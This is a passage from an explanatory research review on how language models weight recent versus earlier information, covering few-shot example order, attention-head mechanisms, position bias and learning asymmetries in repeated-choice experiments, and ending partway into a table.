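Another test could compare scattered tails with the same number of tails in a row. Under steady discounting, the weight of a tail depends only on how long ago it occurred. A learner that looks for changes in the coin's bias would react more strongly to the unbroken run, even after allowing for the position of each tail. Telling the model in advance that the bias will never change would show whether it can stop discounting when discounting is wrong.

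These tests require access to the probabilities a model assigns to words, so Gupta and colleagues used open models. Neither study fitted a discount factor to a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Both studies measured predictions rather than choices between options.

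## How the order of examples in a prompt changes the answer

A model might favour recent outcomes because its architecture gives nearby text more weight, or because it has learned that recent outcomes are often more informative. These explanations are hard to separate using records of outcomes, because recent outcomes sometimes deserve more weight. They are easier to separate using a *few-shot prompt*, in which the user shows the model several inputs with their correct labels, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new input to label. The order of the examples usually carries no information, so if it changes the answer, the model has made an error.

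### Early studies of example order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that changing only the order of the examples in one sentiment task moved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%. The model tended to repeat labels that appeared near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and labels that appeared often (majority-label bias). It also favoured answers that were common in its training data.

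Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures these tendencies and cancels them. The user replaces the new input with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. Neither label suits "N/A" better, so the gap must come from the prompt or the model's existing bias. To correct for this, the user divides the label probabilities for a real review by these figures and rescales the results to add up to 1. A review first rated 0.6 positive becomes 0.39 positive, which changes the answer to "negative".

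Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later version that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that changing the order of the examples could move accuracy from near-record levels to no better than guessing, even in the largest models of the time. But an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. This is hard to explain by recency alone, because if every model simply favoured the last label, the same orders should suit all of them.

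Lu and colleagues also proposed a way to choose an order without more labelled data. The model generates its own practice inputs and predicts their labels under different orders. The method then compares the orders by the entropy of those predictions, which measures how evenly the predictions spread across the labels. An order that makes the model give every input the same label produces low entropy. Lu and colleagues report a 13% relative improvement for GPT-family models across eleven classification tasks.

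### How large the effect is in newer models

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how much accuracy varies when the examples in a prompt are reordered and when they are replaced. The study tested ten sets of examples for each task, each in ten orders. Averaged over 15 models, the standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 percentage points from reordering a set and only slightly more, 2.25 points, from replacing the examples. The table shows both standard deviations for some of the models.

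| Model | Reordering examples | Replacing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.6 | 3.6 |

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically differ by about 6 points. That is far less than the 39-point gap for GPT-3, although the older GPT-3 figure compares extreme orders on a single task. Changes in accuracy also understate how many answers change, because a new order can correct some answers while making others wrong.

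These figures measure how much the order of examples matters, but they don't show which positions have more influence. Li and colleagues found no order that worked well everywhere. The order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another set.

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measured recency more directly. They gave the model OPT-6.7B four examples in all 24 possible orders and estimated how much each example changed accuracy in each position. The size of the effect grew steadily from the first position to the last, by about 2 percentage points in total. The estimates also varied most in the last position, so good examples helped more there and bad ones hurt more.

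*SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects with medical images. It used 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. In nine models with up to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the last example had the matching answer and up to 47 points lower when the first example did. All nine models did better when the matching answer came later.

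Simple copying could produce these results. A model that always repeated the last example's answer would score 100% whenever that answer was right, without learning anything about the images. The two comparisons also overlap, because if only one example has the right answer, moving it to the front puts a wrong answer last. The models were also weak. On the full set of 111 problems, six of the nine scored below the 28% achieved by choosing an example at random and repeating its answer.

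Order may matter much less when the task is easy for a capable model. *Maya a1* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on three classification tasks, rotating the list of possible answers, and the model changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items. However, the test varied the order of the possible answers rather than the order of examples, and with accuracy of at least 96.6%, the model had few close decisions that a small bias could change.

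### When earlier positions work better

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in the same order and moved the whole block between four positions: the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), the end of the system prompt, just before the user's question, and just after it. On four classification and question-answering tasks, placing the examples at the start of the system prompt gave the highest average accuracy across ten open models. Putting the examples after the question changed many answers, often without improving accuracy.

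The best position for the examples varied between models. When the examples followed the question, the share of Llama 3 70B's predictions that improved on mathematics word problems rose from 21.5% to 88%. Qwen 72B also did slightly better on another test with the examples at the end.

Placing the block of examples early worked better on average, which is evidence against a general rule that the text nearest the answer helps most. The experiment doesn't show that the first example outweighs the last, because the order within the block never changed. Putting the block after the question also moves the question further from the answer, which could itself worsen the results.

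### How a model stores and reads examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the process inside three small models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts contained up to twelve short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, so the models had to work out what the labels meant from the prompt.

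The process depends on *attention heads*, parts of the network that gather information from earlier words. In the middle layers, about twenty heads take the class of the sentence before each label and add it to the model's internal representation of that label. Each label then works like a memory slot, with the slot for "foo" holding both the label and the information that it followed a pleasant sentence.

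When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads represent the sentence's class. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call *readers*, compare this class with the class stored in each slot and copy the labels from the slots that match. If the new sentence is pleasant, the readers mainly copy "foo".

Another group of heads detects whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the readers mostly attend to the first word of the prompt and copy no particular label. Finally, about two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call *brakes*, lower the probability of the most recent label.

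They checked these steps by copying internal values between prompts that differed in only one way. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt affected the answer mainly through the labels stored in the slots. Replacing an example's sentence with one from the other class affected the answer through the stored classes. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length had almost no effect.

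### What happens without the readers or the brakes

Gao and Gao also switched off groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average output. They measured the *margin*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's. A margin of zero means the model gives both labels the same probability. The table shows how the margin changed in prompts with twelve examples.

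| Heads switched off | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Qwen's normal margin was 0.68, which makes the correct label about twice as likely as the other, compared with about eight times as likely without the brakes. So the brakes make the model less confident in the right answer on average, but without them it also favours whichever label came last. The average margin doesn't show this bias, because the last label is right in some prompts and wrong in others.

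The bias comes from the readers, which give more attention to later slots. Before the brakes act, the last of twelve slots gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. If the weight rises by the same ratio from each slot to the next, this equals a discount factor of about 0.93 to 0.96 per example. This recency bias is therefore much milder than the bias implied by the lowest discount factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips.

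In the complete model, the brakes roughly cancel this preference when there are twelve examples. Reordering the examples left the average margin unchanged, but it shifted the margin by more than 1 in half of the prompts, multiplying or dividing the odds of the correct label by at least 2.7. The model's normal margin is 0.68, so a shift of that size can easily change its answer. An experiment that reported only the average would miss the effect of order on many individual answers.

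Prompt length can also affect whether the same model favours or disfavours recent labels. In Qwen and SmolLM3, the order effect reversed between prompts with six examples and prompts with twelve. The brakes pushed the model away from the latest label when there were six examples, but mainly offset the readers' pull towards it when there were twelve.

Gao and Gao do not know how training produces the brakes. They expected further training on prompts with many examples, where a recency bias is harmful, to strengthen the brakes. After 400 training steps, the brakes were about as strong as in a model trained on prompts with few examples, and the readers had become more important in both models.

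Brake heads appeared in all four Qwen3 sizes examined, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The heads that carried out the task in the 4-billion-parameter base model still did so after instruction tuning. The study covers only short labelling tasks, and larger models may handle order differently.

### Why position affects attention

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave an earlier explanation of recency, based on Llama-7B and GPT-J. They identified twelve attention heads in each model that matched a new sentence to the labelled examples. Disabling these heads cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Each head's attention to a label depended partly on the label's content and partly on its position, and the position part favoured later labels.

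Yu and Ananiadou then removed the position part from these heads. This reduced the standard deviation in accuracy across example orders by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J, so most of the order effect remained. They attribute the rest to earlier layers, where position also affects which examples shape the model's representation of the new sentence.

A model's architecture can favour both early and recent text. Most language models use a *causal mask*, which means they process each word using earlier words but not later ones. Information from the first example can therefore reach the answer directly or through any later example, while information from the last example has fewer routes. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains that this favours early text more strongly as the number of layers grows. Many ways of encoding position favour recent text instead, by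 giving nearby words more attention within each layer.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates the effect of the mask in an idealized network before any training. Let x be a word's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers, the word's influence on the final position is proportional to

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

With one layer, every position has equal influence, but with two, a word a tenth of the way through the prompt has about 22 times the influence of a word nine tenths of the way through. This calculation leaves out residual connections, which carry each word's representation from layer to layer alongside what attention adds. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent words.

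The causal mask may also make models more sensitive to order in general, because the internal representation of each example depends on which examples came before it. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared models with this mask to models that let all parts of the prompt draw on one another. They gave each model ten examples in 20 different orders and took its most common answer to each question. Of the questions where that answer was right, they counted those that the model got wrong in at least one order.

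On a sentiment task with five labels, the share was 58.4% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL, which has no such mask on its input. The gap was smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the share was 19.5% for Llama and 11.1% for Flan-T5-XXL. The models also differ in their training, so the mask may not explain the whole gap. Flan-T5-XXL was less accurate than Llama on the sentiment task, and a model that largely ignored its examples would also give consistent answers.

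The mask favours early text, while residual connections and many position encodings favour recent text. Training then adds parts such as the brakes, which can cancel or reverse the preference for recent labels, so the architecture alone does not fix the recency effect. The labelling studies also show that order affects answers even when it carries no information, so the effect of order cannot be purely a sensible response to the task.

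### From labelled examples to records of outcomes

A log of tool calls resembles a few-shot prompt because each line pairs an action with a result, as each example pairs a sentence with a label. A model could therefore store and read results in a similar way. In Gao and Gao's prompts, a label that appeared only once was still readable as long as other labels repeated. They did not test tool-call logs, but their account suggests that a single failure among twenty successes should also be readable.

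Position might matter more in a log than in a labelling task. A model chooses between labelled examples mainly by how well each one matches the new sentence. If all 21 lines of a log concern the same currency converter, they match equally well, and position is one of the few things that distinguish them.

Even so, the readers' preference for later slots would have only a modest effect by itself. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the same starting counts, the converter's estimated success rate is 0.903 if the failure came last and 0.950 if it came first. An agent with either estimate would prefer the converter to a rival that works 90% of the time. It would take a stronger recency effect, or some other cause, to make an agent abandon the converter after one late failure.

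Behaviour that counts as majority-label bias in a labelling task can be correct when an agent reads a log. In a labelling task, the number of positive examples often reflects only how someone put the prompt together, so it should not affect the answer. An agent that predicts success after a log of twenty successes and one failure is right to do so, because the number of successes is evidence.

For the same reason, contextual calibration could do harm. If the agent's harness replaced the next call with "N/A" and adjusted the model until success and failure were equally likely, it would remove any recency bias, but also most of what the agent had learned about the converter. Averaging the model's predictions over many orders of the log, as Chlon and colleagues did, would remove the effect of order but keep the counts, so it suits only settings where order carries no information.

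Results from short prompts may not extend to long logs. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for the heads' attention to prompts with twelve examples and found that it failed with eighteen. The formula predicted that total attention to matching slots would grow with their number, but each head's total stayed nearly constant, so each slot received a smaller share. If the same happened in a log, these heads would track the proportion of successes better than the amount of evidence, and they would respond to 9 successes in 10 calls much as they would to 90 in 100.

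In a labelling task, someone else supplies the examples, but an agent's log also contains its own actions, which the agent may copy even after they fail. Temkit tested a case in between, in which three models judged 21 items in one conversation and could see their own earlier answers. When the items ran from clear "yes" cases through ambiguous ones to clear "no" cases, the probability of "no" rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth item. When clear "yes" and "no" cases alternated, the probability showed no significant trend.

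Temkit attributes the rise to the build-up of earlier answers. But the items also moved from "yes" towards "no", so a model that judged each item separately would show a rise too. To isolate the effect of earlier answers, an experimenter would have to present the same item after different histories.

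## Why experiments on repeated choice disagree

Horowitz and Plonsky found models whose choices followed the most recent payoff, while Wang and colleagues found models that rarely reacted to a loss. The experiments differed in several ways, any of which could have contributed to the disagreement.

| | Payoff games | Planets, fixed odds | Planets, reversing odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash |
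| Payoffs shown | Both options | Chosen option only | Chosen option only |
| Warning that the odds may change | No | No | Yes |
| Format of the history | Chat messages or a list | List | List |
| Answer | One letter | One letter | One letter |

### Hidden payoffs

A player that sees only the payoff of the option it chose will switch less often than one that sees both payoffs, even if its memory is very short. Suppose it remembers the last result from each planet and goes wherever that result was better. It leaves a planet only after an empty visit, so unless it has never been to the other planet, its last visit there was also empty. After a loss, both planets look equally bad, and it switches only half the time. In Horowitz and Plonsky's fourth game, exactly one option pays in each round and the player sees both payoffs, so the same player would switch after every loss.

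Hiding a payoff could therefore halve the lose-shift rate without changing how a model learns. But this can't explain the whole gap, because at most settings Wang and colleagues' models switched after fewer than a quarter of their losses. In the chat format, GPT-4o mini also seemed to ignore the other option's payoff, and it still switched after most losses. Neither group tested the same model with the payoff both shown and hidden, so the size of this effect is unknown.

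### A warning that the odds may change

Warnings that the odds may change can't explain the disagreement. Such a warning should make models switch more, because a recent loss deserves more weight if the odds may change. But the models that Wang and colleagues warned were among those slow to switch, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models switched readily even though their prompt did not mention change.

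The warning may still have had some effect. In the reversing game, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 switched after a loss more often than any model did at the least random setting of the fixed-odds game, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. But the model versions, odds and payoffs also differed between the two games, and these differences may fully explain the increase.

### History as messages, a list or a summary

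Horowitz and Plonsky compared leaving past rounds in the chat with listing them all in each new prompt. With the list, the share of choices that matched the option with the better average so far rose from 57 to 67% for Gemini and from 51 to 61% for GPT-4o mini. Much of the gain came from the third game, where one option never pays less than the other. Even with the list, both models mostly followed the last payoff. Wang and colleagues' models also read a list, so the format does not explain why the two results differ.

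*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and two weaker models on a repeated choice among five buttons, one of which paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt gave either the raw list of past rounds or only the number of presses and the average payoff for each button. The summary changed the feedback more than the list did because it left out the order of the payoffs.

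In 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. This happened in 6 runs with only a summary added, 5 with only written reasoning, and 7 with only a hint to balance exploring against using what it knew. It didn't happen in any run with all three.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then kept the hint and the reasoning and compared the two formats in 40 longer runs each. The failure rate was 12% with the list (about five runs) and 3% with the summary (about one), a difference that could be due to chance. The summary also didn't raise earnings. Median earnings were 0.54 with the summary and 0.65 with the list, on a scale where 0 is the expected result of always pressing a poor button and 1 is that of always pressing the best.

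GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison still matters for agents. A model that reads only totals and averages cannot give later outcomes more weight, because the summary doesn't record their order. Replacing an agent's log with totals would remove the recency effect, but it would also remove the evidence that a tool has just broken.

Akke and colleagues (2026) found that recent models chose experiments close to those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the history altogether, the models began to explore again.

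### Model generation

A trend toward less reactive models would not explain all of these results. The models that stuck with their choices are mostly newer than the ones that chased payoffs, but the GPT-4 version that got stuck on poor buttons dates from 2023 and is older than both of Horowitz and Plonsky's models.

Models from 2024 also differed from one another. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o mini, kept using win-stay lose-shift and missed a task's overall pattern. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* reports better results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two reasoning models on the Iowa Gambling Task, where players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards, two of which pay well at first but lose in the long run. All five models scored higher than the 120 human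 players.

The models also had higher fitted "learning rates" than people. In the usual form of the rule fitted there, this number works like a discount factor, multiplying the old values before the latest outcome is added. A higher value therefore means a longer memory, not a stronger recency effect. However, the paper describes people as weighting recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models, which is hard to reconcile with their lower fitted rates.

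### Reasoning before the answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, varied how much two models reasoned while keeping the prompt the same. The models played two games for which the researchers also had human data. The simpler game had two options whose average payoffs stayed fixed for ten rounds, and the other had four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. A short memory is appropriate in the second game because, given its drift and noise, an ideal learner would move its estimate of an option about halfway towards each new payoff.

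More reasoning generally made choices less random and led models to choose options they knew little about more often. In the drifting game, it also reduced losses substantially, though people still did best. Even with reasoning, the models rarely sought uncertain options in that game. They tended to commit most strongly around round 50, as if the payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only later. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had no systematic effect on models without built-in reasoning.

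In the drifting game, people tended to repeat their last choice even after accounting for its estimated value, while models showed no consistent tendency to do so. Wang and colleagues instead found that models repeated their choices more than people did. The analysis may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues measured repetition separately from learning and Wang and colleagues did not.

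The two good decks in the Iowa task have the same average payoff, but one has larger, rarer penalties than the other. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, preferred the other. A player that leaves a deck after each penalty would spend more time on the deck with rarer ones, so the reasoning models may react less to single losses, though five models are too few to establish this.

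*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports a similar division between reasoning and conversational models in risky choices. Reasoning models behaved much the same whether they read the odds or a history of outcomes, and the order of the options did not affect them. Conversational models were sensitive to both how the information was presented and the order of the options. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor. These results are only indirect evidence about recency, because the order of options is different from the order of outcomes.

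Other results show that reasoning does not reliably help a model leave a poor option or try something new. In *Reflection-Bench*, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 61 on an easy game with noisy feedback and odds that reverse, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 71. Scores up to about 68 are consistent with chance.

Akke and colleagues found that reasoning made models cluster their experiments even more closely around earlier ones. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but a stronger intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices. Giving the models a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty partly corrected this.

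### Training

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave three of Google's Gemma 2 models ten buttons and 50 presses. When the models reasoned in writing, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about four buttons and the two larger ones tried about six or seven. Without written reasoning, all three models tried two or three buttons. The models then mostly settled on the best button they had found, even if there was a better one they hadn't tried.

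The largest model often failed to follow its own calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked it to apply a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. It identified the right button in 87% of cases, but even then it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues also wrote histories of random presses in which the last press was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. They call this tendency *frequency bias*, but the most frequent button was also the last one pressed, so a preference for recent actions could produce the same result.

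They then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning that leads to higher rewards. After training, the share of buttons it tried rose by about 12 percentage points. When the history contained ten or fewer repeats, the share of choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a training bonus for pressing untried buttons increased exploration further.

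In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training can make agents more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early and fail badly, even as it raises their average performance. They trained models either on records of expert play or by reinforcement learning, and the trained agents performed on average about as well as standard algorithms. Some agents trained to imitate a standard algorithm outperformed it by exploring less.

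Committing early to one option often gives good results on average, so training that rewards average results may encourage it. This could help explain why newer models, which developers have trained more heavily by reinforcement learning, stay with an option after a loss. But neither study tested the models that Wang and colleagues used.

### A stubborn chooser with a short memory

Part of the disagreement comes from treating choices as direct evidence of memory. Wang and colleagues describe the learning rates of 0.09 to 0.33 in their fixed-odds game as low. Over a long record, a learning rate of a corresponds to a discount factor of 1 − a, so these rates give factors of 0.91 down to 0.67. At 0.91, the last seven outcomes carry about half of the weight, and at 0.67 the last two carry more than half. Gupta and colleagues fitted a range of discount factors to coin flips that includes these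 values, and described their models as discounting old evidence.

A player can therefore forget quickly and still rarely switch. Suppose it has a learning rate of 0.33, values its own planet at 0.75 and values the other at 0.05 after a few bad visits. Two empty visits in a row lower its estimate for its own planet to 0.34, but it takes seven to bring that estimate below 0.05. If its planet gives a reward on 75% of visits, the chance that a given run of seven visits is entirely empty is about 1 in 16,000. An observer who counted switches would call this player stubborn, although its estimates depend mainly on the last few outcomes.

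The conversion is approximate because it assumes a constant learning rate. A learner that counts all outcomes equally, starting from one success and one failure, has a learning rate of 1/3 at the first outcome, 1/11 at the ninth and 1/102 at the hundredth. Its first nine rates span almost exactly the range Wang and colleagues report. Their models settled on one planet early, so much of the evidence about how they learned came from the first few trials. A model that forgets nothing could therefore produce a fitted rate in this range.

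The fitted rule also updates only the chosen planet, so an early bad visit to the other planet keeps its full effect until the player returns. In the coin-flip studies, by contrast, each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones. The conversion therefore describes memory per visit to a planet, not per trial.

The fit can also distort the learning rate because it uses starting values of zero, caps the inverse temperature and does not account for a habit of repeating the last choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates the problem with repetition in its evaluation of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. In a game where the better option changes, a rule that merely repeats choices predicted behaviour reasonably well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a player is learning.

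Wang and colleagues fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses in the reversing game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The table shows the models' rates under the random schedule and how one loss would change an estimate of 0.8.

| Player | Rate after a win | Rate after a loss | Estimate of 0.8 after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
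| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | −0.56 |

By this measure, people follow the latest outcome most closely, the opposite of what Horowitz and Plonsky found. Wang and colleagues warn against that reading, because a high rate may mean that people noticed a reversal and quickly revised their beliefs. The games also differ in how long old results stay useful. The odds changed often in the reversing game, so old results soon became misleading, but the odds never changed in Horowitz and Plonsky's games.

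### A test that would separate the views

A better experiment would keep the set of outcomes fixed and change only their order. For the currency converter with one failure in 21 calls, there are 21 possible logs. A model would read each one and choose between the converter and an alternative that works 90% of the time. It would also estimate the chance that the converter's next call succeeds, so that its belief could be measured separately from its choice. Some prompts would state that the converter's reliability is constant and its failures are independent, others would state that its reliability may change without notice, and the rest would include neither statement.

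Logs with more failures would make it possible to estimate the weight of each position. Twenty calls with four failures can be arranged in 4,845 ways, and a random sample of a few hundred would probably be enough to fit

log odds of choosing the converter = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

Here x₁ is 1 if the latest call succeeded and 0 if it failed, x₂ describes the call before it, and so on. Each w is the weight of the corresponding outcome. Every shuffled log contains 16 successes, so shuffling alone shows only how the weights differ from one another. To find their overall size, the experimenter would also need logs with a different number of failures, such as two or six.

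If a model follows the latest outcome, w₁ will be large and the other weights close to zero. If it discounts older outcomes steadily, each outcome's weight will be roughly a fixed fraction, the discount factor, of the weight on the outcome that came next. If it counts all outcomes equally, the weights will be equal. A model that looks for changes won't fit the formula well, because it also reacts to runs of failures.

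To measure stubbornness as well, the experimenter should write logs with equal numbers of calls to both tools and vary which tool comes last. A model that sticks to earlier choices will favour the tool used last even when that call failed. In an agent's own log, by contrast, the latest outcome always belongs to the agent's latest choice, and the tool the agent prefers usually appears most often.

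If the weights fall equally steeply whether the prompt describes the converter's reliability as constant or changeable, the model is applying a fixed habit. Repeating the test with the rival's results shown or hidden, with reasoning on or off, and on older and newer models would measure how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

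## Whether dramatic outcomes count for too much

A failed call can stand out for reasons other than its place in the log. It may have serious consequences, happen rarely or come with an alarming error message. An experimenter has to separate these features to find out whether an agent overreacts to such failures, because the agent should respond differently to each.

### Size, rarity, sign and wording

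The size of a gain or loss should change what an option is worth, but usually not how often the agent expects it to work. If a successful conversion earns 1 point and a failed one loses L points, a converter with an estimated success rate of 0.913 is worth an average of 0.913 − 0.087L points per call. That is 0.478 if a failure loses 5 points and −3.44 if it loses 50. An agent that also lowers its estimate of the success rate because the loss was large counts the loss twice.

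A rare outcome should move an estimate further than a common one, but only because the agent expected it less. After twenty successes, the estimate is 0.955. A failure would then lower it to 0.913, and another success would raise it to 0.957. The failure would move the estimate 21 times as far, even though the learning rate is 1/23 in both cases. Using a higher learning rate for rare outcomes is an error in a stationary setting, but it can be right where a surprise may mean that the tool has changed.

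The same example shows how to test for an effect of sign, meaning whether an outcome is good or bad. The experimenter has to compare the learning rates for good and bad surprises, which should be equal if both are equally informative. A large drop after a failure does not by itself prove that the agent gives bad news extra weight.

Dramatic wording should affect an agent's behavior only if it carries information. "Service permanently withdrawn" is a good reason to stop calling a tool, but if the tool prints a row of exclamation marks after every failure, they add no information.

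Many experiments vary several of these features together. In the first of Horowitz and Plonsky's games, the loss of 10 was option B's largest and rarest result and its only negative one, so the game cannot show which feature the models reacted to.

### Learning from good and bad surprises

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested whether Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, updates differently after good and bad outcomes. The model visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each, in random order. On each visit it chose between two slot machines, each of which had a 25% or 75% chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed all its past results.

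They fitted a delta rule with one learning rate for results better than expected and another for results worse than expected. Over 50 runs, the first rate averaged 0.87 and the second 0.10. People in an earlier study of the same task also learned more from good surprises, but the difference was smaller.

With those rates, an agent would rate the currency converter at almost exactly 1 after twenty successes. One failure would lower the estimate to 0.90, and the next success would raise it to 0.99. Ten failures in a row would lower it to 0.35, but a single success would then raise it to 0.92. Such an agent gives too much weight to its latest success and too little to its failures.

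In the long run, the upward and downward steps must balance. If a tool works with probability p, and the two learning rates are a₊ and a₋, the average estimate Q satisfies

p · a₊ · (1 − Q) = (1 − p) · a₋ · Q.

With the fitted rates, Q is 0.74 for a machine that wins 25% of the time and 0.96 for one that wins 75% of the time. The better machine still has the higher estimate, but the estimates differ by only 0.22, while the win rates differ by 0.50. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves more generally that learning of this kind converges on an *expectile*, an average that weights outcomes above it differently from outcomes below it.

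In a second experiment, the model also saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. The pattern reversed for that machine, with the model learning more from bad results than from good ones. Good results from the chosen machine and bad results from the rejected one both support the model's choice. Two learning rates, one for evidence supporting the choice and one for evidence against it, fit the model's behavior better than four separate rates. An agent that learned this way would tend to stick to its earlier choices.

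A third experiment added visits on which "someone else" played and the model only saw the result. For the model's own choices, the learning rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's results, a single rate fitted better than two. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry depends on the model making the choice. But the other player's winnings did not count towards the model's total, which could also explain the difference. Their method of comparing fits also penalises extra learning rates, so it could miss a small asymmetry.

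*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran seven psychological experiments, including the casino task, on 35 models. It calls the stronger learning from good surprises an optimism bias. Of the seven well-known models it describes in most detail, all but Google's text-bison showed this bias very strongly. This extends the finding beyond Claude, but the task is the same, so the result may have the same weaknesses.

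### Whether the asymmetry is real

Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to win as much as possible in these games. The trained agents did better than Claude and people, but the model fits showed the same asymmetries in their learning. Schubert and colleagues infer that asymmetric learning is rational in these tasks.

The fit may also show a bias when the learner is in fact playing well. A learner that counts all results equally has a falling learning rate, so later losses barely change its estimates and it stays with its choice. A fit with constant rates cannot represent this decline, but it can reproduce the resulting behaviour by combining a high rate for gains with a low rate for losses. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) makes a related point about human choices. A learner with equal, constant rates can be made to switch less often either by adding a bias towards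 good news or by letting the rates fall over time.

There appears to be no direct replication on current models. The closest evidence comes from the planet game with reversing odds. Two of the three models had clearly higher fitted learning rates for wins than for losses, though the fits assumed that these rates stayed constant.

In *Steering the Herd* (2025), language-model agents underreacted to private signals that agreed with their prior beliefs and overreacted to signals that contradicted them, which is nearly the opposite of the confirming pattern. However, those signals concerned a prior belief, while Schubert and colleagues studied how a model learns about options it has chosen or rejected. A model could underreact to bad news about its own choices and still overreact to evidence against a belief.

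### Payoffs judged against the alternative

A payoff may also stand out because it is better or worse than the alternative. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. The models first learned by choosing among slot machines in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and saw the payoff of every machine in the group after each choice. They then chose between machines from different groups, without further feedback.

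To describe the choices, Hayes and colleagues used a rule that gives each payoff the value

(1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value rescales the payoff to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far, and the relative value does the same using only the payoffs in the current round. The weight ω is between 0 and 1. Suppose payoffs have ranged from $10 to $40 and ω is 0.5. In one pair, a machine pays $24 and its partner pays $20, so the $24 has an absolute value of 0.47, a relative value of 1 and a combined value of 0.73. In another pair, a machine pays $30 and its partner pays $34, so the $30 has a combined value of 0.33. If these payoffs are typical, a player that learns this way will later choose the $24 machine over the $30 one.

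The table shows how often the models chose the machine that had usually beaten its partners in training. An ideal player also chooses that machine whenever it has the higher average payoff, so the models show a bias only if they choose it more often than an ideal player would. For the last column, the prompt also included sentences comparing the payoffs in each round.

| Task | Ideal player | Payoffs listed plainly | Comparisons added |
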